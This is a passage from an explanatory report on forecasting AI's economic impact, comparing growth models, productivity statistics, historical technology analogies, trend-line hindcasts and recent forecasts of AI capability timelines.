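Jones and Tonetti use 0.3, which is why free and unlimited cognitive work would make the economy in their model only about 19% richer. They base this value on studies of how easily firms replace labour with capital, most of which find values below one. The history of computers also supports a low value. As computing became cheaper, the share of American business income paid to the owners of computing fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3%. If cheap computing could easily replace other inputs, firms would probably have spent a larger share of income on it. However, computers could do only certain tasks, so their history doesn't show how easily AI could replace people in other tasks.

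The formula also keeps the amount of manual work fixed, as if displaced office workers never took other jobs. In the example with *σ* at 0.5, if all the people and equipment from the offices moved into manual work and were just as productive there, output would rise fourfold instead of doubling. In Jones and Tonetti's case of cognitive work, letting workers move while capital stays fixed raises the gain from 19% to about 48%. Retraining an accountant as an electrician takes time, so the gain should fall between those two percentages at first. It could exceed 48% once firms build more capital.

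Much of the benefit comes from automating the last few tasks. With *σ* at 0.5, automating 99% of the work by cost can raise output up to 100-fold, and automating 99.9% can raise it up to 1,000-fold. Once machines do everything, this limit disappears and the economy behaves like the *Y* = *A* × *K* one. But if 5% of the work always needs people, the gain from automation stops at 20-fold. After that, the economy can grow only as fast as people improve at the remaining work, which Jones and Tonetti assume is 0.5% a year. A partly automated economy could therefore become far richer than today's and then grow more slowly.

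### Acemoglu's 0.7%

Published forecasts of how much AI will add to annual growth over the next decade range from 0.1% to 30%, according to AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026). The best-known low estimate is from the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu, who calculated in 2024 that AI would raise American total factor productivity by about 0.7% over ten years.

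He multiplied the share of tasks that AI would take over by the saving on each. He estimated that AI would take over about 4.6% of tasks within a decade. Early trials of chatbots suggested that AI would cut the labour costs of those tasks by about 27%, or their total costs by about 15%. Multiplying 4.6% by 15% gives about 0.7%.

Small changes to these inputs produce very different forecasts. In 2024, *Goldman sees significant economic upside from AI adoption* reported that Goldman Sachs assumed AI would eventually automate 25% of work tasks and expected labour productivity and GDP to rise by 15%. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of Acemoglu's data and estimated a gain of 0.7 percentage points a year, about ten times his figure.

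Acemoglu's estimate now looks too low. AI already saves 2.2% of American working hours, according to Bick and colleagues' figures. Labour makes up about 60% of costs, so if workers used all that time to produce more, productivity would rise by about 1.3%, nearly double the 0.7% Acemoglu expected by 2034. People may overstate the time they save, but they would have to report almost twice the true amount to bring the gain down to 0.7%. AI agents can also already do much more than the chatbots in his data.

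### The same formula with bigger numbers

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar calculation to compare three possible futures. Anthropic, whose research institute published the paper, would benefit if people expected AI to have large effects. But the paper doesn't assign probabilities to its scenarios, and readers can check every assumption.

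| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| How often people use AI for them | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Share of all work done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity gain on that work | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Total factor productivity, compared with no AI | +0.7% | +3.1% | +13.4% |
| GDP, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth that year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |

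The modest scenario has the same total productivity gain as Acemoglu's estimate, but reaches it by 2030. In the extreme scenario, people use AI for 7.5 times as much work, and its effect on each task, measured in logarithms, is 2.7 times as large. Together these differences make the productivity gain about 20 times as large. GDP rises more than productivity in each scenario because firms also add capital.

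Faster research accounts for almost none of the growth in these results. Even in the extreme scenario, AI adds only 0.6% to the stock of ideas by 2030, because research still needs physical work and ideas take time to accumulate. The 15.4% growth comes from automating much cognitive work within a few years. It would slow once AI had automated most of that work, unless robots then started to do the rest. Korinek and colleagues leave out rapid progress in robotics and some of the feedback between research and automation, so they regard their estimate of AI's effect on ideas as a lower bound.

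Charles Jones co-wrote both this paper and the one with Tonetti, which projects much slower growth because it assumes that AI will continue the historical trend of automation. In Jones and Tonetti's main simulation, growth rises only to 2.5% by 2075. In another, where machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. A later version raises the 2040 figure to 13%, according to Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026). Bayesian Investor expects automation to come sooner and growth to reach at least 30% by 2040.

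Jones and Tonetti's slow forecast doesn't show whether AI will resemble earlier technologies, because they assume in their model that it will. Their measure of past automation is also uncertain. They asked ChatGPT to estimate how many tasks machines did in each period. Using its estimates, they found that machines' productivity at those tasks had grown at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people's. If automation was half as fast as ChatGPT estimated, that minimum falls to 0.1 points.

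Epoch AI's growth model, *GATE* (2025), starts from computing power instead of past automation. In the model, investment in computing produces more capable AI, which automates more tasks, and the extra output funds further investment. Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* concludes that economists overrate bottlenecks and that investing far more than $500 billion in AI could be worthwhile, but it recommends only moderate confidence in explosive growth. GATE's weak point is the step from computing power to automated tasks, since AI has improved unevenly and its gains on tests have not fully carried over to real work.

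Most economists expect a smaller change even if AI becomes very capable. Ezra Karger and colleagues surveyed economists, AI company staff, policy researchers, skilled forecasters and the public for *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. The median forecast in every group was annual growth of 2.5%, compared with typical official and private forecasts of 1.7% to 2%. Economists who were asked to assume that AI would improve extremely fast by 2030 predicted growth of 3.5% by 2050, according to Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026). Disagreement about AI's capabilities explained only 5.2% of the variation in forecasts. The rest came from disagreement about how a given level of AI would affect the economy, where views about bottlenecks matter most.

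### Growth figures so far

American productivity rose at an annual rate of 4.9% in the third quarter of 2026, the fastest since 2020, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). But quarterly figures are volatile, and productivity rose by 2.4% over the whole year. It has grown by 2.3% a year since the end of 2019, faster than the 1.5% of the previous business cycle but close to the 2.2% average since 1947.

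So far, the economy has therefore not followed Jones and Tonetti's faster simulation, in which income per person was already growing by 4.2% a year in 2020. This is weak evidence against a later acceleration, because AI agents that can do a day's work are very new. GDP differs between Korinek and colleagues' scenarios by only a few tenths of a percent before mid-2026, and nearly all the divergence comes after 2027.

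Revisions to official figures can be almost as large as the effects economists are looking for. The Bureau first estimated productivity growth over the year to the third quarter at 2.1%, then revised it to 2.4%, a change of 0.3 percentage points. In the modest scenario, AI adds only 0.4 points to growth in 2030. Economists would need many years of data to distinguish that from no effect, but they would quickly notice growth of 15%.

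GDP is also growing because companies are building AI infrastructure. *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (Rainey, 2026) reports that investment in computers and related equipment grew at an annual rate of 37.4% in the third quarter. An investment boom can raise GDP for several years even if the data centres turn out to be of little use. Productivity is a better guide to AI's usefulness, although other causes can raise it too.

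Growth could stay at 2% even if AI had a large effect, because AI might be replacing older sources of growth as they fade. One of those sources, the falling cost of ordinary processors, has already weakened.

The share of income that goes to workers might reveal a large change sooner. In the substantial scenario, it falls by about four percentage points in four years, nearly as much as it fell in the four decades after 1980. On the Bureau's measure, the share was 52.7% in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since records began in 1947. But it had been falling since long before ChatGPT, so a much faster decline would be much more informative than a new low. Anton Korinek said in Axios's *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026) that the next year or two will show how quickly AI is improving, how fast it is spreading and how much it raises productivity.

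## How well have analogies and trend lines predicted technology?

People can forecast a technology by extending its past trend or by assuming it will develop as another technology did. Researchers have tested trend lines on dozens of products. Analogies are harder to test because a forecaster can choose which technology to use for comparison.

### Choosing what to compare AI with

To forecast by analogy, a forecaster picks a reference class of comparable past cases, looks for causes they share with the new case, and then applies a number from them to the new case, such as how many years the earlier technologies needed. The table shows forecasts for AI based on three different reference classes, with years counted from ChatGPT's launch in November 2022.

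| AI classed with | What happened | Time it took | Same wait for AI ends in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Physicists discovered fission, then the United States tested a bomb | Under 7 years | 2029 |
| Mobile phones | After the Chicago network opened, half of American adults got a phone | 18 years | 2040 |
| Electricity | After a factory first used an electric motor, motors came to supply 78% of factory power | 45 years | 2067 |

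The answer varies by almost four decades depending on the reference class. The classes are also hard to compare because the phone row is about owning a device, the electricity row is about rebuilding factories, and the nuclear row is about making something work once.

Checking whether the same causes apply to AI can narrow the choice of analogy. Mobile phones had to wait for cheap handsets and network coverage, but chatbots ran on devices people already owned, so the phone analogy has already failed to predict how soon people would start using them. The need to reorganise work, which delayed the gains from electricity, does seem to apply to AI. The nuclear analogy depends on a threshold, as uranium can explode only above a critical mass. AI would have a comparable threshold if it took over AI research and each improvement then made the next one come sooner. People disagree about whether this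 will happen, and those who compare AI with the bomb usually assume that it will.

### AT&T and the 900,000 phones

One of the best-known bad technology forecasts is about mobile phones. As the story is usually told, AT&T hired the consultancy McKinsey in 1980 to estimate how many Americans would subscribe by 2000. McKinsey predicted 900,000 and advised that the technology was not worth pursuing. WatersTechnology's *Toward Mobility* gives this version and puts the actual number at 109 million.

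It is less certain who produced the number than what the number was. According to *McCaw/AT&T History*, it appeared in projections that AT&T filed with the Federal Communications Commission, the American telecoms regulator. In the mid-1990s the business professor Rajendra Sisodia credited it to AT&T's Bell Labs. So What?'s *When McKinsey told AT&T that smart phones were a small market* attributes it to McKinsey, but says the forecast covered the whole world. Some of these accounts could be compatible, since AT&T might have filed a figure that someone else produced for it.

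The United States had 86 million wireless subscribers at the end of 1999, according to the Clinton White House's *The Economic Impact of Third-Generation Wireless Technology*, and the FCC counted 109 million in 2000. The forecast was about 100 times too low if it covered only the United States, and about 800 times too low if it covered the world.

Other companies also underestimated the mobile-phone market. Time's *Shocker! In 1980, Motorola Had No Idea* reports that Motorola, which made the phones, projected 207,399 phones in ten large American markets in 2000. In early 1984 an executive at another telephone company predicted more than two million American subscribers by the end of the century, which seemed boastful at the time, according to RCR Wireless News.

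These forecasters treated the phone of 1980 as a finished product. *So What?* lists McKinsey's reasons, which included bulky handsets and poor batteries. The reasons accurately described the phones then available, but engineers were working on all of these problems, and handsets later became much cheaper. In effect, the forecasters treated the mobile phone like the car phone, an expensive tool for a few businesspeople. RCR Wireless News' *Recapping 15 years of cellular history* says many early estimates were based on only 1% or 2% of people subscribing.

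A simple trend line would have done much better once there was a trend to extend. Kelly's *A finger in the airwaves?*, a paper from the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), puts mobile subscriptions worldwide at about 11 million in 1990 and 55 million at the end of 1994, a fivefold increase in four years. Extending that growth rate to 2000 gives 615 million, 17% below the actual 740 million. Experts were still guessing low in those years. One forecast the ITU collected from the trade press of 1991 and 1992 gave Europe 1.9 million GSM subscribers by 1995, but it had more than seven million by the middle of that year.

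But the same trend line gives 34 billion subscriptions in 2010, or about five for every person on Earth. The real number was 5.3 billion. Nothing in the figures up to 1994 showed where growth would slow, though anyone could have worked that out from the size of the world's population.

Craig McCaw, who ran a small cable-television company, came across AT&T's projections in 1981 and decided to go into mobile phones. In 1994 AT&T bought his company for more than $11 billion.

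### Trend lines tested on dozens of products

Individual examples can't show whether trend lines usually work, because people remember the spectacular ones. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, collected data on the cost and production of 62 technologies, including chemicals, computer hardware, energy and beer, over periods of 10 to 39 years. They tested forecasting rules by hindcasting, which means fitting a rule only to data from before a chosen past date and comparing its forecast with what happened afterward.

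Nagy and colleagues found that Wright's law, in which cost falls with cumulative production, gave the best forecasts. The general form of Moore's law, in which cost falls by a fixed percentage each year, came close behind. They also tested a rule that combined the two, but dropped it because it forecast badly despite fitting the past well. They found that most technologies improve roughly exponentially, contrary to Bill Gates's claim that such improvement is "rare" outside information technology. Information technology differs mainly in improving faster.

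The two laws perform alike because the production of nearly everything in the sample grew exponentially. If output doubles every few years, "cheaper with each doubling of output" and "cheaper every year" are the same prediction. A follow-up, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), found that their errors are usually in the same direction and of similar size. If growth in spending and computing slowed around 2028, AI progress would continue at the same pace under Moore's law but slow down under Wright's. Few historical cases could show which law is more accurate when growth slows.

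Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, measured how quickly such forecasts go wrong. They treated the logarithm of a technology's cost as a random walk with drift. Each year it moves by its average amount plus a random shock, and the shocks add up instead of cancelling out. The forecast is the latest cost plus the recent average change for each year ahead. In this model the expected squared error is

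*K*² × (*m* − 1)/(*m* − 3) × (*τ* + *τ*²/*m*)

where *K* is the estimated size of a typical yearly shock, *m* is the number of past yearly changes used, and *τ* is how many years ahead the forecast looks. The term *τ* comes from shocks that have yet to happen. The term *τ*²/*m* comes from having misjudged the average change, a mistake that grows with every year of the forecast. The table gives the square root of the formula, in multiples of a typical yearly shock.

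| Years ahead | Error using 5 past changes | Error using 16 past changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 4.5 | 2.8 |
| 10 | 7.7 | 4.3 |
| 20 | 14.1 | 7.2 |

Farmer and Lafond tested the model on 6,391 hindcasts for 53 technologies, looking up to 20 years ahead. The errors grew with time much as the formula predicts, but were about 1.4 times as large because good and bad years tend to come in runs. Forecasts more than 11 years ahead were also slightly too optimistic. Using more past data always helped, up to 16 past changes, the most for which a reasonable number of technologies had data.

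Their method gives a range of outcomes as well as a best guess. The price of solar panels had been falling by about 10% a year, and the method predicted that it would probably keep falling, with a 5% chance that panels would cost more in 2030 than in 2013. Experts have often done worse. For several decades, they forecast that American nuclear power would cost about a third of what it did.

These results look slightly better than they should because the technologies were selected with hindsight. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that showed no statistically significant improvement over the whole period, including crude oil and nuclear electricity, whose cost rose. A forecaster in 1970 wouldn't have known to exclude nuclear power. The test therefore shows that trends tend to last among technologies that kept improving.

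The faster a technology improved, the less predictable it was. AI time horizons grow about tenfold a year, faster than anything in the sample, and unlike the sample's data, they don't measure cost. If the pattern still held, they would typically deviate from their trend by a factor of 2.5 to 6 in a year, depending on which of two fitted curves is used. At the current pace, that means running five to nine months ahead of or behind the trend.

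### How often does progress jump?

Random shocks of this kind don't include a machine thousands of times better than the one before it. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation*, which began in 2015, looked for such cases to judge how likely AI is to produce one. The group measured each jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. If a record had been rising by two units a year and then rose by 200 units in five years, it had made 100 years of progress in five, which is a discontinuity of 95 years.

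By 2020 the group had examined 38 trends. It found at least one jump of more than ten years' progress in 20 of them, and at least one of more than a century's progress in 15. Many of these jumps depended on patchy data or an unclear earlier trend. Only ten events, affecting 12 of the trends, produced a jump of more than a century that was clearly outside any reasonable reading of the earlier trend. On average, these jumps made up about 14% of a trend's total progress.

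*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes the ten events and looks for explanations. Some depended on newly discovered physics. Over a thousand years, explosives had gone from about half to twice the power of TNT by weight. The first nuclear weapons, in 1945, were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT, a jump that AI Impacts counts as 7,000 years of progress at once. The Manhattan Project, which built them, also spent about $23 billion in 2018 dollars, probably far more than anyone had spent on explosives research before. The other clear case of new science is a ceramic that conducted electricity without resistance at a surprisingly high temperature.

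Other jumps came when a technology crossed a threshold. Aeroplanes gained speed and range gradually after 1903, but none could compete for the record for the fastest Atlantic crossing until one could fly about 1,600 miles without stopping. When two British airmen managed it in 1919, they averaged about four times the speed of the fastest liner. The first intercontinental missile set a record for similar reasons in 1957, and Grace points out that someone who had followed the speed of rockets could have predicted it. A jump of this kind seems possible for AI too, because an agent that fails too often is not worth supervising, so a gradual rise in reliability could lead to a sudden rise in use.

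A few of the ten offer little insight into technology. The *Great Eastern*, a steamship launched in 1858 that lost money for years, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, apparently because its designer, Isambard Kingdom Brunel, thought building one that large was a good idea.

The size of a jump also depends on what people measure and how they draw the earlier trend. The *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size, but only 11 to 13 years ahead of a curve that was already accelerating. AI Impacts found no clear jump in destructive power per dollar when nuclear weapons arrived. The first transatlantic telegraph was 2,085 years ahead of the trend for a short message, but it was so slow that a ship would have delivered a message of more than about 1,400 words sooner.

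AI Impacts picked trends it thought likely to contain jumps, which is the main criticism of its study. The group acknowledges this and treats its figures as a loose upper limit on how common jumps are. Its cases don't include computers or mobile phones, although it found no jump of more than ten years in telecommunications performance. *A prior for technological discontinuities*, a separate count, found big discontinuities in 12 of 50 technologies. The paper's guess is that closer study would confirm a third of these. That would mean 8% of technologies had a large, clear jump, compared with 32% of AI Impacts' trends.

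Two of the cases were about AI. The rating of the best chess program never jumped by more than ten years' worth of progress between 1984 and 2018. The error rate in image recognition also showed no such jump in 2012, when AlexNet, the neural network that set off the modern boom, won a contest, although the trend before it covered only two years. Large jumps are therefore uncommon but not extremely rare, and AI has mostly advanced without them so far.

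### How have forecasts of AI turned out?

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies how well people predict, ran the tournament on AI's chance of a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Superforecasters, people with excellent records on other questions, put the chance at 2.3%, and subject experts put it at 8.6%. Both groups also forecast scores on three standard tests of AI. Across all four questions, superforecasters gave an average probability of about 10% to what actually happened, and experts about 25%. Both groups were too cautious, and the superforecasters' general talent for forecasting did not make up for knowing less about AI. The forecasts from the institute's later panels on AI and the economy can't be checked for some time.

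Forecasts by people who follow AI closely have both overestimated and underestimated its progress. In August 2025, Ryan Greenblatt wrote in Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that progress that year had been slower than he had thought plausible. He had seen reasonable arguments that AI would reach a time horizon of eight hours by then, but GPT-5's was a little over two. He cut his estimate of the chance that AI could do all AI research by the start of 2029 from about 25% to 15%. He also expected time horizons to double about every 170 days for the next two years, but progress then turned out to be faster.

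In January 2026, when the best measured horizon was about five hours, Ajeya Cotra forecast that it would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 60% chance of falling between 15 and 40. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours, but she went higher in case the recent speed-up was real. In March, after Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours, she called her forecast much too conservative and guessed more than 100 hours.

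METR's figure for the best public model in November was 27 hours. The table compares it with these forecasts and with the value that the old seven-month doubling time would give, starting from GPT-5.

| Forecast | Horizon it implies for late 2026 | Compared with 27 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Seven-month doubling from GPT-5 | 10.5 hours | 2.6 times too low |
| Greenblatt, August 2025 | 15.5 hours | 1.7 times too low |
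| Cotra, January 2026 | 24 hours | Slightly too low |
| Cotra, March 2026 | Over 100 hours | At least 3.7 times too high |

The comparison is not entirely fair, because METR changed its tests in between. Cotra was forecasting results on tasks like the old ones, and she doubted that METR could write enough of them to keep up. Newsroom America reports that the November tasks include some that would take people far longer and others that are more open-ended. A model might therefore have scored higher on a longer version of the old set. ErnestScribbler estimated that METR's horizons could be 2.3 times too short. Correcting for that would give 62 hours, still well below 100, and another month of progress would bring it to about 75. Cotra's first forecast has so far done better than her revision.

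Greenblatt and Cotra both revised their forecasts after a few months of surprising results, and both probably revised them too far. Greenblatt was reacting to slow progress and Cotra to a jump. Cotra's March revision relied heavily on one model whose time horizon METR could measure only very roughly. Two cases are weak evidence, but they fit Farmer and Lafond's finding that forecasts improve with more years of data. Forecasters can also make the opposite mistake and hold on to a trend after it has changed. The forecast of a slowdown in 2026 or 2027 in *METR Time Horizons*, an early 2026 post, may turn out to be an example.

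The scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is harder to score because it is a story with dozens of details. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* summarises its early stages as gradually improving agents in 2025 and 2026, followed in 2027 by coding agents good enough to speed up AI research substantially. Events in the story happen sooner than some of its authors expected. Eli Lifland's median date for a superhuman coder, for example, was 2030.

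In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) compared the authors' scenario with actual events and judged that reality was moving at about 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace. The authors thought their section on early 2026, "Coding Automation", was very accurate. But they had predicted that China would merge its AI projects by the middle of the year, which apparently has not happened, and their largest numerical error was expecting the public to care more about AI.

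Less than three months later, the same group said in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) that events were five months ahead of the scenario. They based this mainly on METR's assessment of Anthropic, from which they calculated that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast. In August, even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of this by November. They now expect a superhuman AI researcher, meaning AI that a company would rather keep than the best human researchers in the world, in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development.

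The August verdict averaged many measures, while the November one compared a single quantity that outsiders cannot check. METR's plausible range for the overall speed-up was 1.3 to 3, and if AI accounts for 80% of it, AI's own contribution could be from about 1.2 to 2.4. Naam, who looked at real work inside OpenAI, found the scenario's time horizons 111 times too long, although much of that gap may come from differences in how people were timed. The forecasters deserve credit for publishing their misses, but a forecast judged behind schedule in August and ahead of it in November because of one report should have wide error bars.

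### When an analogy helps

An analogy can show what will end a trend, which a trend line can't, if it points to a cause that someone can measure in the new case. Moore's method of listing the sources of progress in chips is useful for AI because analysts can count chips, power stations and money, and estimate when each will run short. The history of electricity is useful because it draws attention to how much of their work firms are redesigning, which adoption surveys mostly leave out.

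Knowing how a technology works can be a better basis for prediction than analogies or trend lines. In 1939, a physicist who calculated the energy in a uranium nucleus could see that an atomic bomb, if it could be built, would be millions of times as powerful as TNT for its weight. Nobody could have predicted that from a chart of existing explosives. There is no such calculation for AI yet. The nearest equivalent, the estimate of returns to research effort, is still too uncertain to settle how fast AI will progress.

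Novelty alone is a poor guide for predicting technology. *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability* judged the predictions of breakthrough technologies in MIT's *Technology Review* to be poor, and suggested looking for components that had been improving rapidly for years, as computer chips had. Forecasters can also use large samples of past technologies to measure how often trends break and how fast errors grow, which they can't do with a single comparison.

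An analogy merely restates a prior belief when people choose it for its conclusion and no observation would make them give it up. Those who compare AI to electricity should expect firms that rebuild their work around AI to gain far more than firms that add it to existing jobs. If both gain equally, the comparison is wrong and gives no reason to expect a long delay. Those who compare AI to the atomic bomb should name the threshold and a measurement that would show AI approaching it, such as research that keeps getting faster while the number of chips and people stays the same.
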